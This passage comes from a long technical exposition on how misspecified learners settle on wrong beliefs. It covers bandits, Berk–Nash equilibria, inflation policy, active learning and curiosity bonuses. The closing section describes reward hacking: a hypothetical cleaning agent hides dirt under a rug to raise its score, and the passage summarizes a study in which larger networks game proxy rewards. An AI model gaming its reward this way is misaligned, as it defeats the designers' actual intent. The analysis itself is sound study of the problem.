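Continued experimenting can also end badly. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) proves a result about bandits that covers the following case. Option A pays 1 with probability 0.5, but the agent considers only 0.25 and 0.75 possible and at first thinks them equally likely. Option B pays 1 with a known probability of 0.4, so A is better. As with the coin, the agent's odds depend only on the number of successes minus the number of failures.

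Suppose the agent is patient, with a discount factor of 0.99. Once failures lead by five, it gives the higher probability only 1 chance in 244. The expected loss from another trial then exceeds the expected gain, even if that trial would reveal everything about A, so the agent gives up A by then and never returns to it. Since A fails as often as it succeeds, failures are certain to lead by five eventually if the agent keeps trying it, so the agent is certain to abandon the better option. A more patient agent tolerates a larger lead, but failures are certain to reach that lead too. If the agent's model class is correct, by contrast, the probability of getting stuck with the wrong option falls to zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

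### Which equilibria can last

A problem may have several Berk–Nash equilibria, and learning can't settle on some of them. For problems with finitely many actions and outcomes, Fudenberg and colleagues prove that an agent can settle on a single action only if the action is a *uniform* Berk–Nash equilibrium. This means that if the best-fitting models are grouped by their predictions about the action, the action must be optimal under at least one belief confined to each group. As with the coin, when groups tie, the posterior swings between them, and each group holds nearly all the weight at some point. If the action is a poor choice under one of the groups, the agent will eventually abandon it.

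Their example is a seller who can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller believes the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The low range predicts 3/8 and the high range 5/8, so they fit equally badly. Because 5 is optimal only under the high range, it is a Berk–Nash equilibrium but not a uniform one. After a run of few sales, the seller becomes convinced of the low range and, if short-sighted, lowers the price to 4, which raises true average revenue from 2.5 to 3. But at that price three quarters of customers buy, exactly as the high range predicts, so the sales data convince the seller of the high range and the price goes back to 5.

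Other equilibria do attract the agent. An equilibrium is *uniformly strict* if its action is the only optimal one under every belief over the best-fitting models. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that an action is a uniformly strict equilibrium if and only if the probability that the agent settles on it can be made as close to 1 as desired by starting the agent's beliefs close enough to the best-fitting models. The result holds for every discount factor. Taking the action produces data that keep the beliefs where they are.

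Their example of an underinvestment trap has one good and one bad equilibrium of this kind. The agent chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and its true chances of success are 1/12, 1/2 and 9/10. Its payoff is the effort if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus half the effort in either case, so the best choice is 2, with an average payoff of 0.8. The agent wrongly believes that each step of effort adds 1/6 to the chance of success, and that its unknown skill raises or lowers all three chances equally, by up to 1/4.

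If the agent makes no effort, it succeeds one time in twelve and concludes that its skill is the lowest possible. It calculates that, with that skill, an effort of 2 would succeed only 5 times in 12 and lose 1/6 on average, so it continues to make no effort. If it makes an effort of 2, it succeeds often, concludes that it is highly skilled, and keeps making that effort. Each outcome has a positive probability from any starting belief that doesn't rule out part of the range of skill, so early luck can decide which one occurs. In both cases, the agent's predictions match what it sees.

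An agent can make a large error even when one of the models it considers is very close to the truth. Esponda and Pouzo describe an example by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii, in which an agent exerts effort to learn its own ability. Its chance of success is its ability times its effort, plus a base rate. It makes some effort while it is unsure of its ability, and less as it becomes surer. Suppose its ability is 0.2, and it considers 0.2 and 0.4 as possible values. The base rate is 0.31, but the agent believes it is 0.30.

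When the agent is nearly sure of the correct ability, its effort becomes very small, say 0.05, and its chance of success is 0.32. The correct ability now predicts 0.31 and the false one predicts 0.32, so the data favor the false one. The agent ends up certain that its ability is 0.4. A smaller error in the base rate would not prevent this, because effort keeps falling until the error outweighs the effect of ability.

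### Environments with changing states

In all these examples, the agent faces the same problem every period, but many agents, including most in reinforcement learning, act in a world whose state changes in response to what they do. *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) extends the definition to this case. The KL divergence is now weighted by the long-run frequency of each state-action pair, and a third condition requires these frequencies to be the ones the agent's behaviour produces in the true environment.

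In one of their examples, an agent repeats a task and chooses high or low effort each time. High effort always succeeds. Low effort succeeds more often after a success than after a failure, but the agent believes that low effort always has the same chance of success. Suppose low effort succeeds with probability 0.8 after a success and 0.2 after a failure, each success adds 1 to the agent's payoff, and high effort subtracts 0.3. The best policy is low effort after a success and high effort after a failure, which gives an average payoff of 0.783 per period.

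The misspecified agent sees no reason to treat the two situations differently. When it mostly makes a high effort, it usually comes to the task after a success, so its occasional low efforts go well and it makes more of them. Failures then become more common, and low effort starts to look worse. In equilibrium, the agent makes a low effort in five periods out of nine, and low effort succeeds 70% of the time and seems exactly as good as high effort. The agent earns 0.7 per period, no more than if it always made a high effort. Its estimate of 70% accurately reflects its average experience with low effort but is wrong in both situations.

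Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, prove that Berk–Nash equilibria exist when every policy keeps visiting every state, given some further technical conditions, and develop ways to compute them. Their learning algorithm searches efficiently by treating the candidate models as the arms of a bandit and gradually concentrating on the promising ones. In simulations, it converges to the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which is still a wrong model if the candidates don't include the true one.

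The argument about patience doesn't always carry over to problems where the state changes. In a fixed problem, new information can't lower the value the agent expects from the future, but here an action changes both the state and the agent's belief. Esponda and Pouzo show that a learner's resting point is still a Berk–Nash equilibrium if weak identification holds along with one of three other conditions: the agent believes that the current state has no effect on what follows, the data determine a single prediction for every action in every state, or the agent keeps visiting all states and its intended behaviour settles.

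They give an example that meets none of these three conditions, although the models the agent considers include the true one. The agent can take a safe action forever or pay to look for an investment. It can reach the investment only if a certain hypothesis is true, but the investment pays off only if that hypothesis is false. A learning agent realizes that reaching the investment would show it to be worthless, so it may take the safe action forever. But the definition of equilibrium holds the agent's belief fixed. An agent with a fixed belief would think it might both reach the investment and profit from it, so it would go looking. The definition therefore doesn't count always taking the safe action as an equilibrium, even though a real learner can settle on it.

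## Does more exploration correct the error?

If an agent goes wrong because it avoids the action that would reveal its error, making it explore more works when its model class contains the truth. When the class does not contain the truth, more trials of the right action may leave the error in place or even strengthen it. A bandit with two arms and two models shows why.

### Two models, each right about one arm

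The agent knows that rewards vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 1. It considers two models of the means, V and G.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True mean | 1 | 2 |
| Model V | 1 | 0 |
| Model G | 0 | 2 |

Each model is exactly right about the arm to which it assigns the higher mean and wrong about the other. An agent that believes V pulls arm 1 and earns 1 less per round than it would from arm 2.

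With this noise, a model's KL divergence is half its squared error. On arm 1, V has no error and G is off by 1, so each pull raises the log-odds of V against G by 0.5 on average. On arm 2, V is off by 2 and G has no error, so each pull lowers them by 2. One pull of arm 2 therefore cancels four pulls of arm 1. If a share q of all pulls goes to arm 2, the log-odds of V change on average by

0.5(1 − q) − 2q = 0.5 − 2.5q

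per pull, which is positive as long as q is below 0.2. An agent that starts with V will therefore tend to keep it unless more than 20% of its pulls go to arm 2.

This threshold exists only because the agent's model class does not include the true model. Suppose the agent also considered a model with the true means, 1 and 2. Pulls of arm 1 would not distinguish that model from V, since both predict 1, but each pull of arm 2 would raise its log-likelihood relative to V by 2 on average. Ten pulls of arm 2 would typically favour it by a factor of nearly 500 million, however often the agent pulled arm 1. When the agent can choose only between V and G, though, accurate data about arm 1 can outweigh accurate data about arm 2.

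### Random exploration

A greedy agent pulls arm 1 as long as it assigns V a probability above 2/3. Suppose it also pulls arm 2 in a random 10% of rounds. The log-odds of V then rise by an average of 0.25 per round, or 250 over a thousand rounds, which makes the agent almost certain of V. By then it has pulled arm 2 about a hundred times, for an average reward close to 2 with a standard error of 0.1, so V's prediction of 0 is off by about twenty standard errors. The agent has become more certain that arm 2 is worse than arm 1, even though arm 2's average reward has been twice as high.

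The 20% threshold describes the average, so an agent that explores less can still give up V through early luck. If the agent starts 99% sure of V and explores at the 10% rate, the probability that it ever stops preferring arm 1 is at most about 41%. Otherwise it grows more and more sure of V. Many agents explore by picking any arm at random, so half of those picks go to arm 1. Such an agent would have to explore in more than 40% of rounds to be sure of giving up V.

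Designers often reduce the exploration rate over time so that the agent loses less reward to exploration. Suppose the agent pulls arm 2 with probability 1/t in round t. The number of trials of arm 2 grows without limit, but it is only about ten by round 10,000. The rate is above 20% only in the first four rounds. If V remains after those and the next few, later trials are too rare to displace it.

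A decaying schedule can succeed if it starts with enough exploration. An agent that is 99% sure of V and picks its arms by coin toss needs five or six rounds, on average, to start preferring arm 2. But if it has already pulled arm 1 a thousand times, it needs about 250 pulls of arm 2 to outweigh the evidence from those pulls.

### Optimism

An optimistic agent rates each arm by the highest mean that any plausible model gives it, and pulls the arm with the highest rating. Suppose it treats a model as plausible until the model's probability falls below 1 in 1,000. It rates arm 1 at 1, the mean under V, and arm 2 at 2, the mean under G, so it pulls arm 2. The rewards average 2, as G predicts, and the agent soon discards V. If it starts by giving V and G equal probability, the chance that noise ever makes it discard G instead is at most about 1 in 1,000.

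Optimism solves this case because the agent acts on the model with the highest prediction and so tests it, but the agent has to be optimistic from the start. If it begins at even odds, the probability of G typically falls below the cutoff after about fourteen pulls of arm 1, and an agent that became optimistic only then would no longer try arm 2.

### A third arm that both models underrate

If we add a third arm whose true reward is 3 but whose mean is 0 under both V and G, the optimistic agent rates it at 0 and never pulls it.

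Forcing the agent to try arm 3 doesn't help. V and G make the same prediction for that arm, so any reward is as likely under one as under the other, and Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged. This holds even after a hundred forced trials, when the average reward is about thirty standard errors above what both models predict. Arm 3 is still not the best choice under either model, so when the forced trials end, the agent goes back to arm 1 or arm 2 and earns at most 2 per round instead of 3.

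More data on arm 3 can't correct this error, since the agent already has all the data it needs. An agent that chose trials for their information would skip the arm too, because its models make the same predictions about it. A fit test, which compares a model's predictions with the actual rewards, would reveal the problem immediately.

### Thompson sampling

When the agent's model class included the true model, Thompson sampling (acting on a model drawn at random from the posterior) was enough to guarantee good results in the long run. Dai and colleagues analyze the case where the class doesn't include the true model, and give a complete classification for two arms and two models.

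If both models recommend the same arm, the agent never pulls the other arm, even if that arm is better. If they disagree, model 1 is the one that recommends arm 1, and the outcome depends on Δ₁ and Δ₂, the average changes in model 1's log-odds from one pull of arm 1 and one pull of arm 2, respectively. The gap is the difference between the arms' true means.

| Regime | Condition | Long-run belief | Average loss per round |
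|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | Δ₁ > 0 > Δ₂ | Settles on one model, and chance decides which | Zero if that model recommends the better arm, otherwise the whole gap |
| Uniform dominance | Δ₁ and Δ₂ have the same sign | Settles on the model that fits both arms better | Zero if that model recommends the better arm, otherwise the whole gap |
| Self-defeating | Δ₁ < 0 < Δ₂ | Never settles | The gap times the share of pulls that go to the worse arm |

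V and G are in the self-confirming regime, with Δ₁ = 0.5 and Δ₂ = −2. The agent pulls arm 2 with a probability equal to its belief in G, so the 20% threshold now applies to the belief itself. When the agent is more than 80% sure of V, the data favour V on average, and when it is less sure, they favour G. Suppose it is 90% sure of V, draws G, and gets a reward of 2 from arm 2. Its confidence in V falls to 55%, and it will probably settle on G. If it was 99% sure, its confidence falls only to 93% and tends to recover. The agent also draws G less often as it becomes surer of V. Dai and colleagues prove that the agent can settle on either V or G with positive probability, and that the probabilities depend on where it starts. If it settles on V, it loses 1 per round forever.

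Under uniform dominance, the outcome doesn't depend on luck, but it can still be bad. If we replace G with a model H that puts the means at 0 and 5, H correctly recommends arm 2 but overrates it by 3, while V underrates it by only 2. V fits better on both arms, with Δ₁ = 0.5 and Δ₂ = 2.5, so the agent is certain to end up with V and the worse arm. More exploration speeds this up. An agent that divides its pulls evenly becomes sure of V three times as fast as one that never tries arm 2. Optimism doesn't help either, because the optimistic agent pulls arm 2 expecting 5, gets 2, discards H and settles on arm 1. Optimism solved the original case only because G was right about arm 2.

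In the self-defeating regime, acting on either model produces data that favour the other. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a seller who misjudges how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose true average sales at price p are 15 − 2p, with a standard deviation of 1, but the seller considers only a high-demand model, 12 − p, and a low-demand model, 8 − p. The best price is 6 under the high-demand model and 4 under the low-demand model. At a price of 6, the seller sells 3 units on average. The high-demand model predicts 6 and the low-demand model predicts 2, so the data favour the low-demand model and a price of 4. At that price, average sales are 7 units. The high-demand model predicts 8 and the low-demand model predicts 4, so the data favour the high-demand model and a price of 6 again.

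The seller's log-odds can't drift in one direction forever, so in the long run it charges each price half the time. It earns 23 per period on average but could earn 28 by always charging 4. Demand never changes, though an observer might take the price changes for a response to a changing market. The cycle occurs only if the seller underestimates how strongly customers respond to price. Dai and colleagues show that a seller that overestimates this response eventually settles on one price, which may be the wrong one.

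With more than two models, an agent may discard some and keep switching among the rest. Dai and colleagues consider a case in which the models' errors are random and symmetric. With M models, the evidence can balance across all of them at once with probability 2^(1−M), or 1 in 512 for ten models. Large sets of models therefore tend to shrink to a few, or to one, even when none is true.

### Keeping a separate average for each arm

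An agent can escape all the bandit errors above with a much simpler method, which is to average each arm's rewards separately and use no data from one arm to judge another. Suppose it starts with V's estimates, 1 and 0, and gives each the weight of ten observations. After n pulls of arm 2, its estimate for that arm is about 2n/(n + 10), which passes 1 after ten pulls. At a 10% exploration rate, this takes about a hundred rounds. Decaying exploration also works, though more slowly, if the number of trials grows without limit. If the agent also tries arm 3, it learns that this arm gives a reward of 3.

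Exploration succeeds here because the model class is wide enough. An agent that keeps a separate average for each arm can represent any combination of means, including the true one, and pulls of arm 1 never change its estimate for arm 2. In problems with few actions and fixed rewards, this is a good reason to prefer separate averages to a more elaborate model.

Exploration becomes impractical when the agent has too many averages to estimate. To tell apart two actions whose means differ by 1, an agent needs about 16 trials of each, which gives each average a standard error of 0.25. If an action consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, there are 1,048,576 possible actions, and 16 trials of each come to nearly 17 million. With 30 choices, the total is about 17 billion. If the best action also depends on the situation, the agent needs a new set of averages for each situation. Most of them would stay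 empty, because the agent would never meet the same combination twice.

The categories also have to be fine enough. To learn the caretaker's schedule, the cleaning robot would need a separate average for each hour, and its model would first have to include the hour as something that might matter.

An agent in a large environment therefore has to generalise, using what it learns from some actions to judge others. This makes learning possible with a realistic amount of data but also restricts the combinations of beliefs the agent can hold. If none of the allowed combinations is correct, accurate data about common actions can again outweigh accurate data about rare ones.

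### Patient agents

All these rules add exploration by a fixed formula. A patient Bayesian agent instead weighs the value of the information, but its models determine what it expects to learn. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) studies an agent that acts in continuous time and considers two models, both wrong.

Their main example is a seller who can charge a low, middle or high price. Under one model, the high price earns 1 and the low price loses 3. Under the other, the low price earns 1 and the high price loses 3. Both models predict that the middle price earns 0, so charging it doesn't help the seller choose between them. In fact, the low and high prices each lose 1.3 and the middle price loses 0.3. When the seller charges the high price, the true result of −1.3 is closer to −3 than to 1, so the data count against the model in which that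 price is best. The same happens with the low price.

An impatient seller eventually becomes unsure enough to choose the middle price. Since that price provides no information, the seller stays there and loses 0.3 per unit of time. A sufficiently patient seller never settles. Whenever it is unsure, it expects to find out soon which extreme price is profitable, and it considers that knowledge worth the cost of another trial. It keeps switching between two prices that each lose 1.3, so patience makes it worse off by 1 per unit of time. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that a Bayesian seller need not reject its models even then, because those models give every sequence of results a positive probability.

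In the choice between V and G, the agent's patience does not affect which long-run beliefs and actions are possible. Both arms are informative, and Fudenberg and colleagues prove that for problems of this kind the possibilities are the same at every discount rate. Like the overconfident agent, an agent that is nearly certain of V expects to learn too little from switching arms, so it keeps pulling arm 1.

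The results are much better for an agent whose class of models includes the true one. If the best action under each model is also informative, a sufficiently patient agent is certain to end up choosing the action that is actually best.

### Escaping high inflation

Experiments and rare shocks can sometimes lead an agent to abandon a self-confirming belief, even when none of the models it considers is correct. Economists have studied this most closely in inflation policy.

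*Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) models an economy in which inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than the public expected. The public correctly anticipates the central bank's target, so only accidental departures from the target affect unemployment. The bank doesn't know this. It estimates how unemployment varies with inflation, then uses the estimate to pick the target that minimizes the sum of squared inflation and squared unemployment.

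QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, a lecture from an online computational economics course, works through an example in which unemployment averages 5%. In equilibrium, a central bank aims for 5% inflation and misses slightly each period. Every miss surprises the public, and unemployment moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The bank concludes that unemployment equals 10% minus inflation, which makes 5% the best target. It believes zero inflation would mean 10% unemployment, but unemployment would still average 5% because the public would expect zero inflation.

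Average inflation also depends on how the bank analyzes its data. If the bank estimates how inflation varies with unemployment and then inverts the result, inflation in the same economy averages 10%.

Cho and colleagues call the bank's position an "experimentation trap". The bank would have to vary its target to discover that the target doesn't affect unemployment, but it sees no reason to do so until it knows this. Suppose it varied its target at random around 5%, with the same standard deviation as its accidental misses. The public would anticipate the changes in the target, so unemployment wouldn't respond to them, and the estimated effect of a point of inflation on unemployment would shrink from −1 to −0.5. The bank would then calculate that its best target was 3%. Moving to 3% would be a much larger experiment than the random changes, and would weaken the apparent trade-off further.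 This would continue until the bank saw almost no trade-off and brought inflation close to zero.

A run of unusual shocks can start the same process without an experiment. If unemployment happens to be high in several periods when inflation overshoots its target, the trade-off looks weaker than it is, and the bank lowers its target. For this to happen repeatedly, the bank must give more weight to recent data. In simulations for QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation*, a bank first escapes after 77 periods on average if it gives its newest observation a weight of 2%, and after about 405 if the weight is 0.5%.

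Forgetting would also help the agent with V and G. Suppose the evidence from past pulls loses 2% of its weight each round. The log-odds of V then average no more than 25, however long the agent has pulled arm 1, and about eleven pulls of arm 2 in a row are enough to make it switch to G. Even at a 10% exploration rate, random exploration will usually cause this switch within a few hundred rounds. The agent then stays with G, because the evidence from arm 2 is much stronger.

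The central bank's escape doesn't last. Once the bank holds its target steady near zero, inflation again varies mainly because of accidental misses. As the bank's memory of the high-inflation years fades, it rediscovers the short-run trade-off, mistakes it for a lasting one and raises its target. In a QuantEcon simulation of 20,000 periods with a weight of 2%, the target averages about 2.5% and repeatedly drops towards zero and climbs back.

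The model may help to explain why American inflation fell when Paul Volcker was chairman of the Federal Reserve. Sargent, Williams and Zha estimate that by the early 1980s, policymakers' beliefs about the trade-off had changed enough to account for the fall.

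## Does choosing the most informative data help?

An agent can also explore by looking for the observation that would teach it the most, which computer scientists call *active learning*. An active learner chooses each query based on the answers so far, while a passive learner learns from a random sample. A query may be a laboratory experiment, an action in an environment or a question to a person about what they want.

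Active learning can save a lot of data. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses the standard example of searching for a threshold. Suppose a drug works at every dose above some unknown level between 0 and 1. A learner that always tests the middle of the remaining range halves it each time, so ten tests locate the threshold to within a thousandth. With random doses, the same precision takes on the order of a thousand tests.

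But the method relies on there being a single threshold. If the drug works only between 0.3 and 0.6, the first test, at 0.5, succeeds, and the learner never tries a higher dose. It closes in on 0.3 and concludes that the drug works at every dose above that, which is false for doses above 0.6, or 40% of the full range.

### Expected information gain

The usual measure of how informative a query will be goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, define the *expected information gain* of a query x as

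EIG(x) = Σ p(y | x) × KL(p(θ | x, y) ‖ p(θ)),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. Here p(θ) is the learner's current belief about the models θ, and p(θ | x, y) is its belief after the answer y. The KL divergence measures how far that answer would move the learner's beliefs, and the formula averages this over all the answers.

The learner doesn't have the answer yet, so it must take the probabilities p(y | x) from its own models. As Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, an active learner therefore relies on its models twice, first to choose the data and then to interpret them. If the model class is misspecified, both steps can go wrong. In the bandit with models V and G, the third arm had an expected information gain of zero, although both models were badly wrong about it.

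### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true function is y = x² for x between −1 and 1, and each observation has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner considers only straight lines, y = a + bx. For such models, a query's expected information gain increases with the learner's uncertainty about the line's height at that point. This uncertainty is always greatest at one end of the interval, so the learner alternates between querying −1 and 1. The true value is 1 at both ends, so the learner settles on the line y = 1.

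Its mean squared error over the whole interval is the average of (1 − x²)², which is

1 − 2/3 + 1/5 = 8/15 ≈ 0.53.

A learner that samples the interval evenly settles on y = 1/3, the average height of the curve. Its error is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.09, one-sixth as large.

The active learner's own data don't show the problem, since the line y = 1 fits perfectly at both ends. After many queries, the learner calculates that a query in the middle would be only half as informative as another at an end. But the answer in the middle would be close to 0, ten standard deviations from the 1 it expects. Even so, if the learner already had 100 observations from the ends, this answer would lower its line only from 1 to 0.99.

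A somewhat richer model class can have the same problem. For polynomials of degree k, the most informative queries concentrate on k + 1 points, and a polynomial of degree k can pass through any k + 1 values. When a learner fits parabolas, it queries x = −1, 0 and 1, which is enough to recover x². But if the truth is x³, the answers at those points are −1, 0 and 1, so the learner chooses the line y = x, which fits them perfectly. Its error is then more than three times that of the best model in its class.

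### Active learning bias

Even very slight misspecification can make active learning harmful. Sugiyama (2005), in *Active Learning for Misspecified Models*, fitted parabolas to 100 noisy observations of the curve 1 − x + x² + cx³, so the model class is correct only when c is zero. The standard active method distributed its queries to minimize the error expected under a correct model. The table gives the average squared errors, multiplied by 1,000.

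| Cubic term c | Passive learning | Standard active learning | Reweighted active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 | 1.34 | 1.99 |
| 0.04 | 2.62 | 3.27 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | 6.87 | 303 | 5.94 |

With c = 0.04, the curve looks almost the same as a parabola, but standard active learning already does worse than passive learning. With c = 0.5, its error is 44 times as large.

Sugiyama's remedy was to give more weight to observations from regions that the learner had sampled too rarely. This beat passive learning on all eight practical data sets in the study, while the standard method clearly beat passive learning on only three. Reweighting requires some data from every region, so it can't help a learner that queries only the two ends of an interval. Sugiyama also warned that when a model is badly wrong, even the best queries won't make it work, and the learner needs a different model.

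Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested choosing queries by expected information gain. *Active learning bias* is the extra error that comes from training on unrepresentative queries. In 1,000 simulated experiments where the true function was quadratic, choosing informative queries beat random sampling when the learner's model class contained parabolas, but did worse when it contained only lines. For models of this kind, the choice of queries doesn't depend on the answers, so the learner could list every query before the experiment, and even a surprising answer wouldn't change the next one.

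In a second test, the learner asked simulated people to choose between gambles. It assumed they followed expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice, but they actually followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real people better. The learner predicted choices across all 200 gambles less well after asking the most informative questions than after asking random ones.

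Sloman and colleagues found that the bias disappeared from the line-fitting experiments when the learner assumed ten times as much noise. Almost all the improvement came from less confident predictions, and hardly any from better queries. In the straight-line example, such a learner would still arrive at y = 1 but be less sure of it.

Other remedies change how the learner treats surprising data. Barlas and colleagues consider a learner that searches for two hidden objects while some of its readings are corrupted. The learner fails to locate them using ordinary information gain, but succeeds with a version that gives less weight to suspicious readings. This makes sense when sensors are faulty, but a reading that exposes a wrong model can look just as suspicious. With one common choice of weights, an answer ten standard deviations from the prediction gets about a tenth of the maximum weight,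 so the learner would discount the observation from the middle of the curve. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) instead plans queries for the worst case. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (2026) warns more generally that when the model is misspecified, the queries ranked as most informative can make a learner confident in a false conclusion.

### Splitting the error into three parts

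To see what better queries could achieve, Tang and colleagues compare three functions: the truth f*, the best model in the class f̄, and the model f̂ that the learner ends up with. They split the learner's mean squared error into

E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)],

where E is the average over all the points at which the learner will have to make predictions. No choice of data can reduce the first term, which is the error of the best model. The second measures how far the learner ends up from that model. The third is positive when the two errors tend to point in the same direction, and negative when they tend to cancel.

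For the learner that settled on y = 1, the terms are 4/45, 4/9 and 0, which add up to 8/15. The third term is always zero for straight lines, because the best line's errors average out, but it can be nonzero for nonlinear models.

Tang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error. It builds on work by Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, who showed that unrepresentative data can amplify the effect of misspecification. For a class of N models and n observations, the error is, with 95% probability, at most

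C × (B² + 224M² ln(20N)/(3n) − 2A)

when A is negative. (When A is positive, 128 replaces 224 and √3 replaces 2.) C is the largest ratio between how often a point occurs in the target population and how often it occurs among the queries. B is the largest gap between the best model and the truth, M is a limit on the size of the outcomes, and A is the average of (f̂ − f̄)(f̄ − f*) over the queries. More data shrinks only the middle term, while C multiplies everything, including the misspecification.

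If the learner queries only the two ends of the interval, C is infinite and the bound is useless. If it spreads 10% of its queries evenly over the interval, C is 10. With unlimited data, the bound is then 11.6, while the actual error is 0.45. The bound shows which quantities matter, but in this example it is far too loose to predict the error.

Based on this analysis, Tang and colleagues propose a rule called R-IDeA, which scores each possible query by multiplying three factors:

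- its expected information gain;
- a factor that is higher if the query makes the whole set of queries more representative, with a setting λ that controls its strength;
- a factor that is higher where the current model disagrees with a second model g by more than a margin τ. The learner trains g to fit the same data while staying apart from the current model.

The third factor is meant to find points where the learner's error adds to the best model's error, since correcting the learner's error helps most there. But the derivation ignores the signs of the errors. In practice, the factor favours points where two models disagree, whether the errors there add up or cancel.

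The first experiment was a larger version of the straight-line example. The learner used ten queries to fit a line to the curve 1 + 2x − 0.5x² between x = −4 and x = 4. With unlimited data, the best line would have an error of 5.7, and a line fitted only at the ends would have an error of 34.1. Averaged over 20 runs, R-IDeA had the lowest error, and plain information gain did worse than random sampling.

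R-IDeA also did best in two harder problems, locating two sound sources from 30 readings and predicting drug levels from ten blood samples. Its queries were the least representative of any method in both problems, so representativeness can't explain its advantage there, but disagreement with a second model might. The results also depended on the settings. R-IDeA did worse than random sampling in the drug problem with λ = 0.25 and in the sound problem with λ = 1. Tang and colleagues leave open how a learner should choose these settings.

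### When a rival model exposes the error

Active learning can beat random sampling even when every model is wrong. In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, Hanneke (2025) proves that for every class of classifiers, a suitable active learner needs fewer labelled examples than a passive one to get close to the best classifier in the class. But it can't do better than that best classifier. For the drug that works only between 0.3 and 0.6, the best threshold is 1, which predicts that the drug never works. That prediction is wrong for 30% of doses. To do better, the learner needs a model with a different shape.

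Suppose the learner is choosing between the line y = 1 and a rival, y = |x|, and considers them equally likely. Both predict 1 at the ends, so querying there now has zero expected information gain. In the middle, the line predicts 1 and the rival predicts 0, so a single answer is enough to decide between them. The expected gain there is about ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for two equally likely models. The learner therefore queries the middle, gets an answer near 0 and rejects the line.

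The rival, |x|, is also false, but its mean squared error is only 1/30, one-sixteenth of the line's. Informative sampling can thus expose a wrong model even when no model in the class is true, as long as another model predicts better where the first one fails. Psychologists use the same method to choose gambles that distinguish between theories of decision-making. Once the learner has rejected the line, though, it has no other model to compare with |x| and no reason to look for the remaining error. Sloman and colleagues suggest adding some exploratory queries and alternating between flexible models, visual inspection and model revision.

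### Curiosity and the noisy TV

In reinforcement learning, designers often encourage exploration with a *curiosity bonus*, an extra reward for observations that might improve the agent's world model. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces two versions to papers Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. One rewards the agent for prediction errors, and the other for reducing them.

Rewarding errors can work well when the model class is wrong. Suppose the straight-line learner has visited the middle once and then always returns to the point where its error is largest. It divides its queries between the middle and the ends and settles on y = 1/2. Its mean squared error is then 7/60 (about 0.12), less than a quarter of the error from maximizing information gain.

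A bonus for prediction errors has a weakness called the *noisy TV* problem. If a television in the environment shows random static, the agent can never predict the next picture, so it keeps earning the bonus by watching and stops exploring. This happens because the bonus rewards both *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data can reduce, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment.

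In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) instead reward the agent when its prediction error falls below the level expected before the last update of its model. Static soon stops earning a reward because the agent never gets better at predicting it. They tested this on a simulated car with an extra action that froze the car and showed random numbers. The share of possible states that the agent visited fell from 76.5% without the noisy action to 67.0% with it, a relative drop of 12%. Six other methods dropped by 33% to 86%, although four of them had explored more than this one without the noise.

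A bonus for improvement can also lead the agent away from errors that no model in its class can correct. The robot whose models leave out the caretaker's schedule can never do better than predict a 50% chance that the door will open. Once it predicts 50%, the bonus for pushing the door falls to zero, as it would for static. Rewarding the robot for disagreement among its models would not help either, since they would all come to predict 50%.

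Bhaskara and Wang take the current prediction error and subtract an estimate of the error that will remain after training. They acknowledge that this estimate includes errors caused by the model's own limits as well as true randomness, and they consider steering the agent away from both an efficient use of a limited model. The robot would therefore treat the caretaker's schedule as random noise and move on.

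## Can exploration show an agent that its objective is wrong?

Informative queries and curiosity bonuses can improve an agent's world model. Whether exploration can also correct the agent's objective depends on whether the agent treats its reward as the definition of what it should achieve or as evidence about what its designers want.

If the cleaning agent that could hide dirt under a rug treats its sensor's count of clean-looking squares as the definition of its objective, nothing it could observe would be evidence that the objective is wrong. It may learn that the owner is annoyed, but that annoyance will affect its choices only if it changes the count.

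Exploration can even make such an agent behave worse. Suppose it takes ten steps to carry a piece of dirt to the bin and two steps to cover it with the rug. An agent that has never tried the rug carries the dirt to the bin, as its designers intended, because it knows no faster way to score. When it explores and discovers the rug, it scores five times as much per step and stops removing dirt. The objective was wrong from the start, but the error did no harm while the agent didn't know about the rug.

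### Better search for the wrong objective

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this effect systematically when most such agents were small networks trained for one task. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, then scored them by a true reward not used in training. They varied how well the agents could search for high-scoring behaviour mainly by changing the size of the networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

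Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases they also earned less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size because the agent's behavior changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*.

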